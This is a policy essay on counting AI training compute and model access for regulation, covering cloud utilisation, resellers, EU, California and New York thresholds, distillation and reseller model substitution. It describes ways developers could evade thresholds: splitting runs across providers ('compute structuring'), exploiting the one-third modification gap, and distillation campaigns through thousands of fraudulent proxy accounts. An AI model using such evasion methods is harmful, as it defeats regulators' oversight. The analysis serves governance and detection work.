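The number of chips and the hours are on the invoice, and the peak rate is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is much less certain. A provider that can't measure it may use a default figure or infer it from power use, and any error in that figure causes a proportional error in the compute estimate.

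| Utilisation | Total for 1,000 H100s over 30 days |
|---|---|
| 11% | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 20% | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The lowest figure is plausible, since it is the one reported for Musk's company before it leased out Colossus 1. If a reporting duty began at 10²⁴ FLOP, this customer would reach the threshold at 39% utilisation. It would therefore have to report under a default of 40% but not under one of 35%, even though its actual use was the same. The number format also matters, because an auditor who applied the same 40% to the 8-bit peak would get twice the total.

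A provider can improve on a default estimate by reading the counters built into the chips or by measuring how much data moves through their memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to performance. Even good measurements give only an upper limit on a training run's operations, since some of the operations counted may belong to other work.

Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's 16-bit peak, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations for that cluster, so about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A regulator who watched only customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss a customer with 45,000 who could pass the threshold in the same 90 days.

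### Capacity and work done

The 2023 executive order set reporting thresholds for both the total operations used in a training run and the capacity of a cluster. Companies had to report any cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second and fast enough internal connections. A cluster of 38,000 H100s reaches only about 7.5 × 10¹⁹, even at the 8-bit rate, so it could have performed a reportable training run in 90 days without being a reportable cluster.

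Heim and colleagues want providers to record both the total compute a customer uses and the rate of use, because a developer can split a training run between providers over time. Suppose a developer trains a model on 38,000 H100s at one provider for 30 days, then moves the partly trained model to a second provider and later to a third. Each provider supplies only a third of the 10²⁶ operations, but can see that the customer is using compute fast enough to pass the threshold in 90 days, and could ask what it is for.

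Chip-hours add up correctly because two customers can't use the whole of the same chip in the same hour. Adding up rights to capacity, however, can count the same machines more than once. Cloud customers can reserve machines for days or months, or pay for extra ones on demand, and some contracts promise burst capacity, the right to expand to a stated maximum at short notice. Providers can promise the same spare machines to several customers because those customers rarely all need them at once.

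Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips and five customers, each of which has reserved 1,500 chips and may use up to 4,000 when there is spare capacity. The reservations take up 7,500 chips, so any one customer can add the remaining 2,500 and reach its maximum if the other four stay within their reservations. All five could truthfully declare access to 4,000 chips, for a total of 20,000, twice the number that exist. A regulator limiting each customer's capacity should use the 4,000 figure, because any one customer could use that many, but a regulator calculating a national total should count the provider's chips instead.

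### When a reseller stands in between

Now suppose the customer with 1,000 H100s is a reseller that divides them equally among 20 developers. The wholesaler reports one customer with 720,000 chip-hours. The reseller reports 20 customers with 36,000 each, the same total. Both reports are accurate, but adding them gives 1.44 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1 × 10²⁴.

Identifying who used the chips is a bigger problem than getting the total right. The wholesaler's report lists a large customer, the reseller, that trains nothing. The reseller's report lists 20 small customers that used about 5 × 10²² FLOP each. If one developer opened 12 of those accounts under different names, neither report shows that it used 60% of the chips.

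It is better for both the wholesaler and the reseller to report, so long as each entry records whether the customer is a reseller and only the final users' hours go into the total. Excusing the reseller would remove the double count, but also the names of everybody who used the chips. If the wholesaler were excused instead, the regulator would have to rely on a reseller that may be a small company in another country. When both report, the wholesaler's 720,000 hours are the most the reseller could have sold, though the reseller may honestly report less because some of its chips will have stood idle.

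The wholesaler often can't identify the reseller's customers by monitoring its machines. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning the whole server, and install all the software themselves. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network in this case. It could probably tell from power use and network traffic that 1,000 chips are busy, but the accounts of the reseller's 20 customers are in the reseller's software.

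### Splitting a run between providers

A developer can also avoid notice by renting directly from several providers at once. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a large bank transaction to avoid a report. The research organisation RAND has studied it with a game-theoretic model, in which the developer and a would-be detector are opponents who respond to each other's choices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes RAND's example. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a developer could in theory hide as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. By the audit formula, each job would take about ten H100s running for a month at 40% utilisation, and a provider would have no reason to examine a job that small.

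The arithmetic in the example works, but training one model through 58 separate jobs is harder. Usually, each job trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the jobs regularly exchange updates to keep the copies in sync. This used to require very fast connections, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, needed to synchronise the copies only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice regular bursts of data going to the same addresses, but a developer can hide the pattern by lengthening the intervals. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way, compared with BLOOM's 176 billion, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier models.

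Heim and colleagues think that a well-placed threshold would deter most splitting of training runs across providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used to train today's models, a developer that wants to train the next generation would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few providers are big enough to take a share. This argument is convincing for a run of 10²⁷ operations under a threshold of 10²⁶, but a run of 2 × 10²⁶ would need only three providers. Resale also weakens the argument, because the developer could sign contracts with eleven resellers that might all rent from the same two wholesalers.

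*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* reaches a more hopeful conclusion and proposes a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. It supports the method by analysing how a developer might split or alter its jobs, but does not test it on a working cloud. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, however, describes work divided among providers as hard to detect unless those providers share information.

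### Pooling the records

Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a platform, modeled on information sharing in banking, where cloud companies would share information about customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism, and protects them from liability when they do. A bank that has seen one odd transfer can ask another bank whether it has seen related ones.

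The arrangement would need changes before it could work for compute. Banks share information under section 314(b) when something looks suspicious, but a split training run looks like ordinary business to each provider, so cloud companies would have to pool routine totals for every customer. Section 314(b) is also voluntary, and a developer trying to hide a training run would pick providers that hadn't joined. Even if every provider took part, somebody would have to work out that 58 accounts belonged to one developer from the identity details that customers can most easily fake.

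Pooling would also make double counting more harmful, because a shared platform adds entries together. If the wholesaler knew the name of a developer buying from the reseller, and both companies uploaded the developer's 400,000 chip-hours, the platform would show 800,000 and might wrongly flag the developer as having reached a threshold.

Providers that compare customer records may also run into competition law. Google rents compute to Anthropic and also competes with it, and could infer from a jump in Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips that a large training run had begun. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the commercial sensitivity and the possible antitrust problems, and call for a technical system that would let providers compare records without revealing them. A neutral body could instead add up the records and contact the providers only when a total crossed the threshold, but it would then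 hold a detailed picture of the whole industry's training plans, which spies and thieves would want.

The US Constitution may limit what the government can ask providers to monitor. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the state, and *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that courts may treat a provider as a government agent if it has no independent purpose for monitoring customers' data. Billing is such a purpose, so using the hours on an invoice is probably legally safer than using telemetry that a provider collects only because a regulator wants it. A duty to report European customers to Washington could also become part of the dispute over sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements that allowed such transfers.

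Heim and colleagues answer many of these privacy concerns by pointing out that their scheme covers only a few very large companies, and that the law protects companies' data less strictly than individuals' data. But a pool limited to very large customers would miss a developer that split its work into small jobs. To find the 58 jobs in RAND's example, providers would have to share records on everyone who rents ten H100s for a month, including university laboratories and small startups.

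## The case for counting the training run

A developer that splits a training run into 58 jobs still knows about all of them. Each cloud provider has only its own invoices, but the developer has the finished model, the data and the logs of the whole run. Some lawmakers have therefore made the developer responsible for adding up the operations used to train a model. If the total passes a threshold, the developer takes on extra duties. This applies regardless of who owns the chips, which country they are in or how many resellers rented them out.

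The developer can even do the sum without mentioning hardware. For many large language models, training takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

operations, where the parameters are the learned numbers in the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, whether the developer uses one building or fifty. Neither a register of chips nor a cloud provider's customer list can give that figure for a run spread over several sites.

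The training compute figure also matters because it roughly tracks a model's capabilities and a developer can estimate it before training starts, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. It also tracks cost, so a threshold applies to the developers with the most money. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because it would usually end up with a weaker model. But compute tracks capabilities only loosely, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute each year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore want thresholds to be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination.

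### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

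The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total before its main training run begins. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer should keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's development.

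The guidelines offer much the same formula as the one for auditing cloud providers, and the developer enters all the chips it used, including rented ones. Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model, also counts. So does generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by another model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

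These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly concern other parts of it, and none alters the 10²⁵ threshold.

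In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

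California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers apply the test themselves. Their main duties are to publish information about their models and safety practices and to report serious incidents to the state. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition has no exception for rented chips. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating the data is not part of training.

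New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Rented compute and fine-tuning should therefore count in New York too, and synthetic data probably raises the same doubt.

### One run on two sites

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,950 H100s of its own and 1,625 that it rents. Both groups run for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The developer's own chips perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the rented ones about 5 × 10²⁴, for a total of

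6 × 10²⁴ + 5 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The model's training compute is over the EU threshold, though neither site has hosted a run of that size. An inspector at the developer's data centre would find enough chips for a little over half the total, and the cloud provider's records would show a customer that used half the threshold amount. If the developer had rented from five resellers instead, each would have recorded a tenth of the threshold amount, and the developer's total would be the same.

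The total is approximate. The guidelines let a provider use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer whose true total was nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ could therefore report just under 10²⁵ and conclude that it was below the threshold. Some allowance is necessary, because developers have to estimate before training is finished. But a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lower number, though the guidelines require it to document its method and assumptions.

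### Models built on other models

Counting by model avoids the confusion between owners and tenants, but it can count the same compute more than once, because developers often build several models on one base. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a base model and then 2 × 10²⁴ on each of five variants. Each variant's total, including the base, is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding the five totals gives 5.5 × 10²⁵, almost three times the 1.9 × 10²⁵ that the developer used, because the base is counted five times.

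As with chips, counting the base model's compute toward each variant is a problem only if someone adds the figures together. Each variant benefits from the base, so a test of one model's capabilities should include the base's compute. A regulator that wanted to know how much compute the developer had used, or how much training took place in Europe, would have to count the base only once. The EU avoids part of the problem by treating everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as development of the same model.

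Deciding what to count is harder when another company modifies the model. If the modifier inherited all of the base model's training compute, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large open model would have the same duties as the laboratory that trained it. But a company that inherited none of it could do a large amount of extra training on somebody else's model and never reach the threshold.

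The EU treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that poses systemic risk. A modifier that exceeds the cutoff with such a model must notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, but its technical documentation need only cover the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure and describes such cases as exceptional.

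The test gives sensible results in most cases. Suppose one company trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and another continues training it with 5 × 10²⁴ more, or 83% of the original amount. The second company becomes the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total, and the first keeps its duties for the smaller model.

It also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and a second company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. But the second company used only 31% of the original amount, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test, and the first company isn't responsible for changes that another company made independently. There may then be nobody who has to report the model. This can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations,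 since adding just under a third takes it past the threshold.

A chain of modifiers could create a larger gap. If three unrelated companies each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have had 90% more training than the original, but none of the three would have crossed the one-third threshold. The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications. The Commission could still act in both cases, because it calls the one-third figure indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. But it would first have to find out about the model, which the threshold was supposed to ensure.

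Two companies may also train a model together from the start. If one supplies 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the other 5 × 10²⁴, and each reports only its own share, neither reaches the threshold. If both report the whole run, a single model may look like two. Under the guidelines, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, and officials have to decide case by case. A company that pays another to develop a model and then markets it is the provider. The partners should agree in their contract which company will report, and the others should tell that company how much compute they supplied in total.

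Distillation lets compute spent on one model benefit another. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student", which can be much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Suppose training the teacher takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, generating the student's training data takes 10²⁴, and training the student takes 4 × 10²⁴. Under the EU guidelines the teacher's training doesn't count, so the student's total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold.

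If a teacher model's training compute counted toward its students, ten students of one teacher would each be assigned the same 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even a tiny student would be over the threshold. Excluding that compute is reasonable as long as the teacher is reported separately. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A developer that kept its teacher in the laboratory and released only the student might argue that neither had to be reported. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if it is used internally for processes essential to a product, which could cover the teacher, but it has not applied this rule to distillation.

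The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a different approach by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of compute. A rule like this covers large students without adding the teacher's operations to their totals. It is harder to apply when the student's developer has obtained the outputs through resold accounts, which the teacher's developer may not know about.

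### What to leave out

Developers and regulators also disagree about which operations belong to a training run. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recommends a fairly narrow count. The Commission's count is wider in some respects.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count the same as any other | Count the same as any other |
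| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | Left out |
| Failed or discarded work | Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments left out | Discarded versions and branches left out |
| Synthetic data | Generation counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Separately trained models | Included if their weights are merged into the model; reward models left out | Included only if developers train them further as one model |
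| Several variants of one base | Provider's later development belongs to the same model | Only the best variant reported in a period such as six months |
| Accepted inaccuracy | 30% of the reported figure | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

Recomputation is the easiest item to settle in principle. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This gives the chips extra work but doesn't train the model any further. Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations, so repeating every forward pass adds about a third to the total. A run that counts as 9 × 10²⁴ operations without recomputation would then require 1.2 × 10²⁵ from the hardware. An official comparing the developer's declaration with readings from the chips would find an innocent discrepancy of 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

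Whether to count failed runs is more contentious. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. Before it, companies run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Counting only the final run can miss most of what the developer spent. The Forum would exclude discarded branches because the final model doesn't contain information from them. The Commission similarly excludes compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans.

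The argument against such exclusions is that they create loopholes. The developer decides which branches to discard, and can do so after seeing the results. It also decides whether to train two models together or separately. Under the Forum's rules, a chat model and a separate model that checks its answers, each trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, count as two models below the EU threshold, even if customers always use them as one product. The count would be the same whether the developer designed the system this way for good engineering reasons or to stay under the limit.

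The loopholes matter more as training methods change. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, at 90 to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and further training in reasoning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training. A rule that covered nearly all training compute when almost all of it went into one run can now miss a substantial share.

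The dispute arises partly because narrow and wide counts serve different purposes. A narrow count is suitable for judging whether one model is likely to be highly capable, because compute that never influenced the model is weak evidence of its capability. A wide count is better for judging how much a developer can do. The developer could serve both purposes by reporting separate figures for pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data, distillation, recomputation and discarded runs. An official could then add up the figures a rule required and check that no base or teacher model was counted twice in a larger total. This would take some work, but developers of models this large already have to track how they allocate their compute. Itemising would also make it harder to leave a compute-heavy stage out of the total unnoticed.

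### Testing the developer's figure

Even with a perfect definition, the developer calculates its own total. It chooses the method, holds the logs and knows which runs took place. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and impose fines, but it needs a reason to suspect that the total is wrong.

Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a false compute figure. Developers could submit two estimates, one based on hardware and one on the model's size and training data, and officials could question any large difference. Officials could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, although a real advance in algorithms would look the same. Employees with legal protection could tell officials about false figures. None of these methods is conclusive, and a developer that invents its token count can adjust its hardware estimate to match.

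Cloud providers' records are harder to adjust. In the two-site example, the provider's invoice shows 1,625 H100s for 90 days, or 3.51 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declared only 10²⁴ operations for the rented part of the run, it would be claiming to have used 8% of the capacity it paid for. This is possible, since a company may rent chips for several purposes or use them inefficiently, but an auditor could ask for an explanation.

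It isn't clear that the EU can obtain these records. Erben and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the current Act gives the Commission legal authority to access cloud providers' data, and they expect some providers to resist in order to protect customer confidentiality. Foreign laws might also prevent providers outside Europe from helping.

The records also cover only the rented chips. The developer ran the other 6 × 10²⁴ operations on its own hardware, where the only invoice is for electricity. A company like Google, which trains its models largely on its own machines, could run all of the operations this way. Unless the chips can provide proof of what they computed, officials checking such a company would depend mainly on its own logs and on employees willing to contradict them.

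## The case for counting accounts, licence seats and copies of a model

The total compute a developer used to make a model doesn't show who uses the model afterwards. A model causes harm or gives an advantage only when someone runs it, for example to break into a bank or overtake a business rival. Some developers and officials therefore want to know which people and organisations can use a model through accounts and licence seats, and who holds a copy of its weights.

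The developer is well placed to keep this count for a model it runs itself, because every request arrives under an account, whoever owns the chips. The developer can refuse a request or close the account. It can also see what the customer asked for, which a company that rents out chips normally can't.

Knowing the user matters most when the purpose of a request isn't clear from its content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and then build software to optimise them. The stated aim was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the same atlas could have helped someone design paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological filter let most of the work through because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. The company learned from the conversations that the work was part of a state-supported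 research programme, and it banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that a filter can't reliably separate medical from military work at this level, and that developers should offer such abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, but it is hard to see what evidence a better filter could have used.

### Access by name

Anthropic restricted access in this way to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities had caused concern. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the company shared it in April 2026 with a small group of enterprise partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, but not with the public. With so few customers, a developer can vet each one thoroughly, and a regulator could ask for the complete list.

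But the list names organisations, while the people who log in are employees and contractors. Within days of the release, Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group was using Mythos. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the report, one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was located. The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published.

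Anthropic has confirmed less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to EM360Tech, public statements at the time placed the alleged entry point outside Anthropic's core infrastructure. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account but doesn't confirm it. The breach is therefore credibly reported but not established. If the report is right, Anthropic's list of partners could have been accurate and still have left out everyone in the group.

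### What each unit misses

An employer usually buys each seat for one person. The number of accounts or seats can be higher or lower than the number of users, and copies of weights are no easier to count.

| Unit | How the count gets too high | How the count gets too low |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One user opens several | A reseller passes many customers' requests through one |
| Seat | An employer pays for seats that nobody uses | Several people share one sign-in |
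| Customer | The developer and two cloud platforms each list the same company | Each service has a record of only part of the company's use |
| Copy of the weights | The developer and its hosting contractor both list one copy | Each expects the other to list it |

A company might pay for 100 seats, of which 60 have one user each, ten are shared by five people each, and 30 are idle. The company has 110 users, so a count of 100 seats is nearly right, but only because the idle seats offset most of the sharing. If the company cancelled the idle seats, the count would fall to 70 while the number of users stayed at 110.

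Dividing use between platforms is a bigger problem for a rule with a threshold. Suppose a developer must vet any customer that sends more than a million requests a month. One customer sends 400,000 to the developer's own service and 350,000 to the same model on each of two cloud platforms. Its total is 1.1 million, but no service records enough requests to trigger the check. The customer may have split its requests only to keep working when one platform fails. The developer could add the three figures only if the cloud companies told it who their customers are.

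It is hard to decide what counts as a copy of a model's weights. A developer with millions of users loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, and adds or removes copies as demand changes during the day. Counting all of these copies would be less useful than counting the places from which somebody could take the file and the people who have access to it there. If a contractor hosts the model, the developer and the contractor may both leave that copy out of their counts, as can happen with leased chips.

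Nobody can count the copies of a model whose weights are public, because anyone can download, copy, alter and run the file without an account. Download counts don't help much, since one person may download the file twice and another may share a single download with a hundred colleagues. The developer can't recall the copies either. Officials could still count the chips needed to run such a model at scale, or the customers of large companies that offer it as a service.

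### A control on exported weights

The United States' short-lived Diffusion Rule, better known for its chip quotas, required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Cleary, BIS would presume approval for 18 listed allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and presume refusal for everywhere else. The requirement also covered some weights produced abroad. Models with published weights were exempt, and BIS said it knew of no such model above the threshold.

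The exemption made sense because officials can't control a public file, but it also let a developer escape the control by publishing its model. A foreign customer who used an account to send requests to a model in Virginia also needed no licence under this control, because the customer received answers, not weights. Where a licence was needed, it was for a transfer, so unless its conditions required more, officials would have known that a copy had gone to a data centre in Brazil, for example, but not how many further copies the staff there made.

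US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. In its rule on model weights, BIS waived the resulting licence requirement for people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. Laboratories therefore did not have to seek a licence for each foreign engineer, but the government lost one way to learn who had access to the weights, including at contractors. Commerce dropped the control on weights with the rest of the rule, so companies never had to show that they could track them.

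### Thousands of accounts, a handful of companies

The clearest evidence that account totals can mislead is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it did not publish the records behind them.

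Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, businesses that resell access through accounts they control. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It spread its traffic between Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms, and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

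The count of 24,000 accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of users. Anthropic traced the campaigns to three companies, but some of the accounts may also have served many other people who only wanted cheap access to Claude. The average of about 670 exchanges per account isn't unusual, since a busy programmer might send that many in a month or two. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for accounts that behaved alike.

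By September Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is conspicuous. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account correctly traced to one company could still have had several users.

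Moonshot's accounts would have been much harder to notice. Anthropic writes that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as output from its Kimi model. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, and a limit low enough to catch that would also stop most ordinary customers.

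The people who wrote those requests had signed up for Kimi, so a list of Claude's customers would not have included them. Inc. Russia, summarising the same Anthropic report, says DeepSeek forwarded more requests, over 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Proxy services also use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. The developer's records then name a real customer that has passed every identity check, but somebody else is using the model.

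Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with the accused companies, supports export controls on China and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

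The US government supports the general accusation. An advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued jointly, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies, including all three from Anthropic's February disclosure. It also says that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, which would make a count of seats too low. But the agencies don't confirm Anthropic's account totals, and parts of the advisory look careless. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. It seems reasonable to accept that large-scale resale took place and to treat the exact numbers as one company's estimates.

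### The model sold and the model served

Most buyers of resold access are probably not trying to copy a model. Lawfare describes students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China who pay up to 70 to 90% less than official prices. Resellers keep prices low partly by splitting subscriptions among customers and selling records of those customers' conversations. Some may also save money by supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

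Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether buyers got the model they paid for. They examined the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used commercial language models. Of these, 21 sent requests to an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for the resellers' addresses elsewhere and identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers. They chose three popular ones and tested eight models from each.

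Fingerprinting compares a model's answers to a set of questions, designed to bring out differences between models, with the answers of known models. Of the 24 combinations tested this way, 11 (45.83%) did not match the model on sale. Another three matched, but their answers differed from the official version's by an unusual amount. Only ten had neither problem.

In six of the eleven mismatches, the answers resembled those of a weaker model. Two resellers' "GPT-5", for example, resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official price. In the other five, the answers resembled those of a close relative of the advertised model, sometimes a newer or larger one. These could be real substitutions or fingerprinting errors, and are weaker evidence that the buyer was cheated.

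To measure the method's error rate, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three that substituted other models. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven flags. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint can't prove which model is behind a service, and they don't extend the result to the 14 resellers they didn't test. Their measurements date from September to December 2025, and resellers can change models at any time.

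Even a matching fingerprint didn't guarantee the same quality. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they scored around 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official version. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. Price had no clear relationship with accuracy.

A regulator therefore can't rely on a reseller's customer list, even if the reseller keeps it honestly by its own standards. Some of its "GPT-5 customers" may never have used GPT-5, and some of Kimi's customers were using Claude without knowing it. A scientist who tests a resold model for safety may also publish results about the wrong model.

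### Tying use to a person

The American agencies recommend more identity verification. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. It may also ask for proof of identity from accounts in restricted countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to Inc. Russia. But a check based on a customer's apparent location would have missed most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, because they appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An identity check at sign-up also doesn't stop a thief from using a verified customer's credentials later.

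A developer can make a seat harder to share by requiring its holder to sign in with a particular device or security key. This would probably stop much casual sharing, but it would inconvenience hospital staff who share a terminal, and it is hard to apply to software that sends requests without a person present. A determined seat holder could still submit other people's questions. Limiting use per seat restricts how much a group can get out of one subscription, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists constant use without idle periods among the warning signs.

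Linking related accounts addresses splitting more directly. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, which made them look like one operation. Moonshot used several types of account and was harder to detect. Linking can also group unrelated people, such as students on one university network or customers of one payment company.

Even an accurate detection system would flag many honest users, because fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 23,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,800 honest ones. Since about four in five flagged accounts would be honest, a developer would need further evidence before banning anyone, and a way for customers to appeal.

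Customers can appeal only if they know they are under suspicion. Help Net Security reports that the agencies' advice allows developers to send suspected copiers to a less capable model without telling them. This would make the stolen answers less valuable, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would pay for one model and get another, much like the buyers in the reseller study. An open refusal would be safer for a medical or scientific user.

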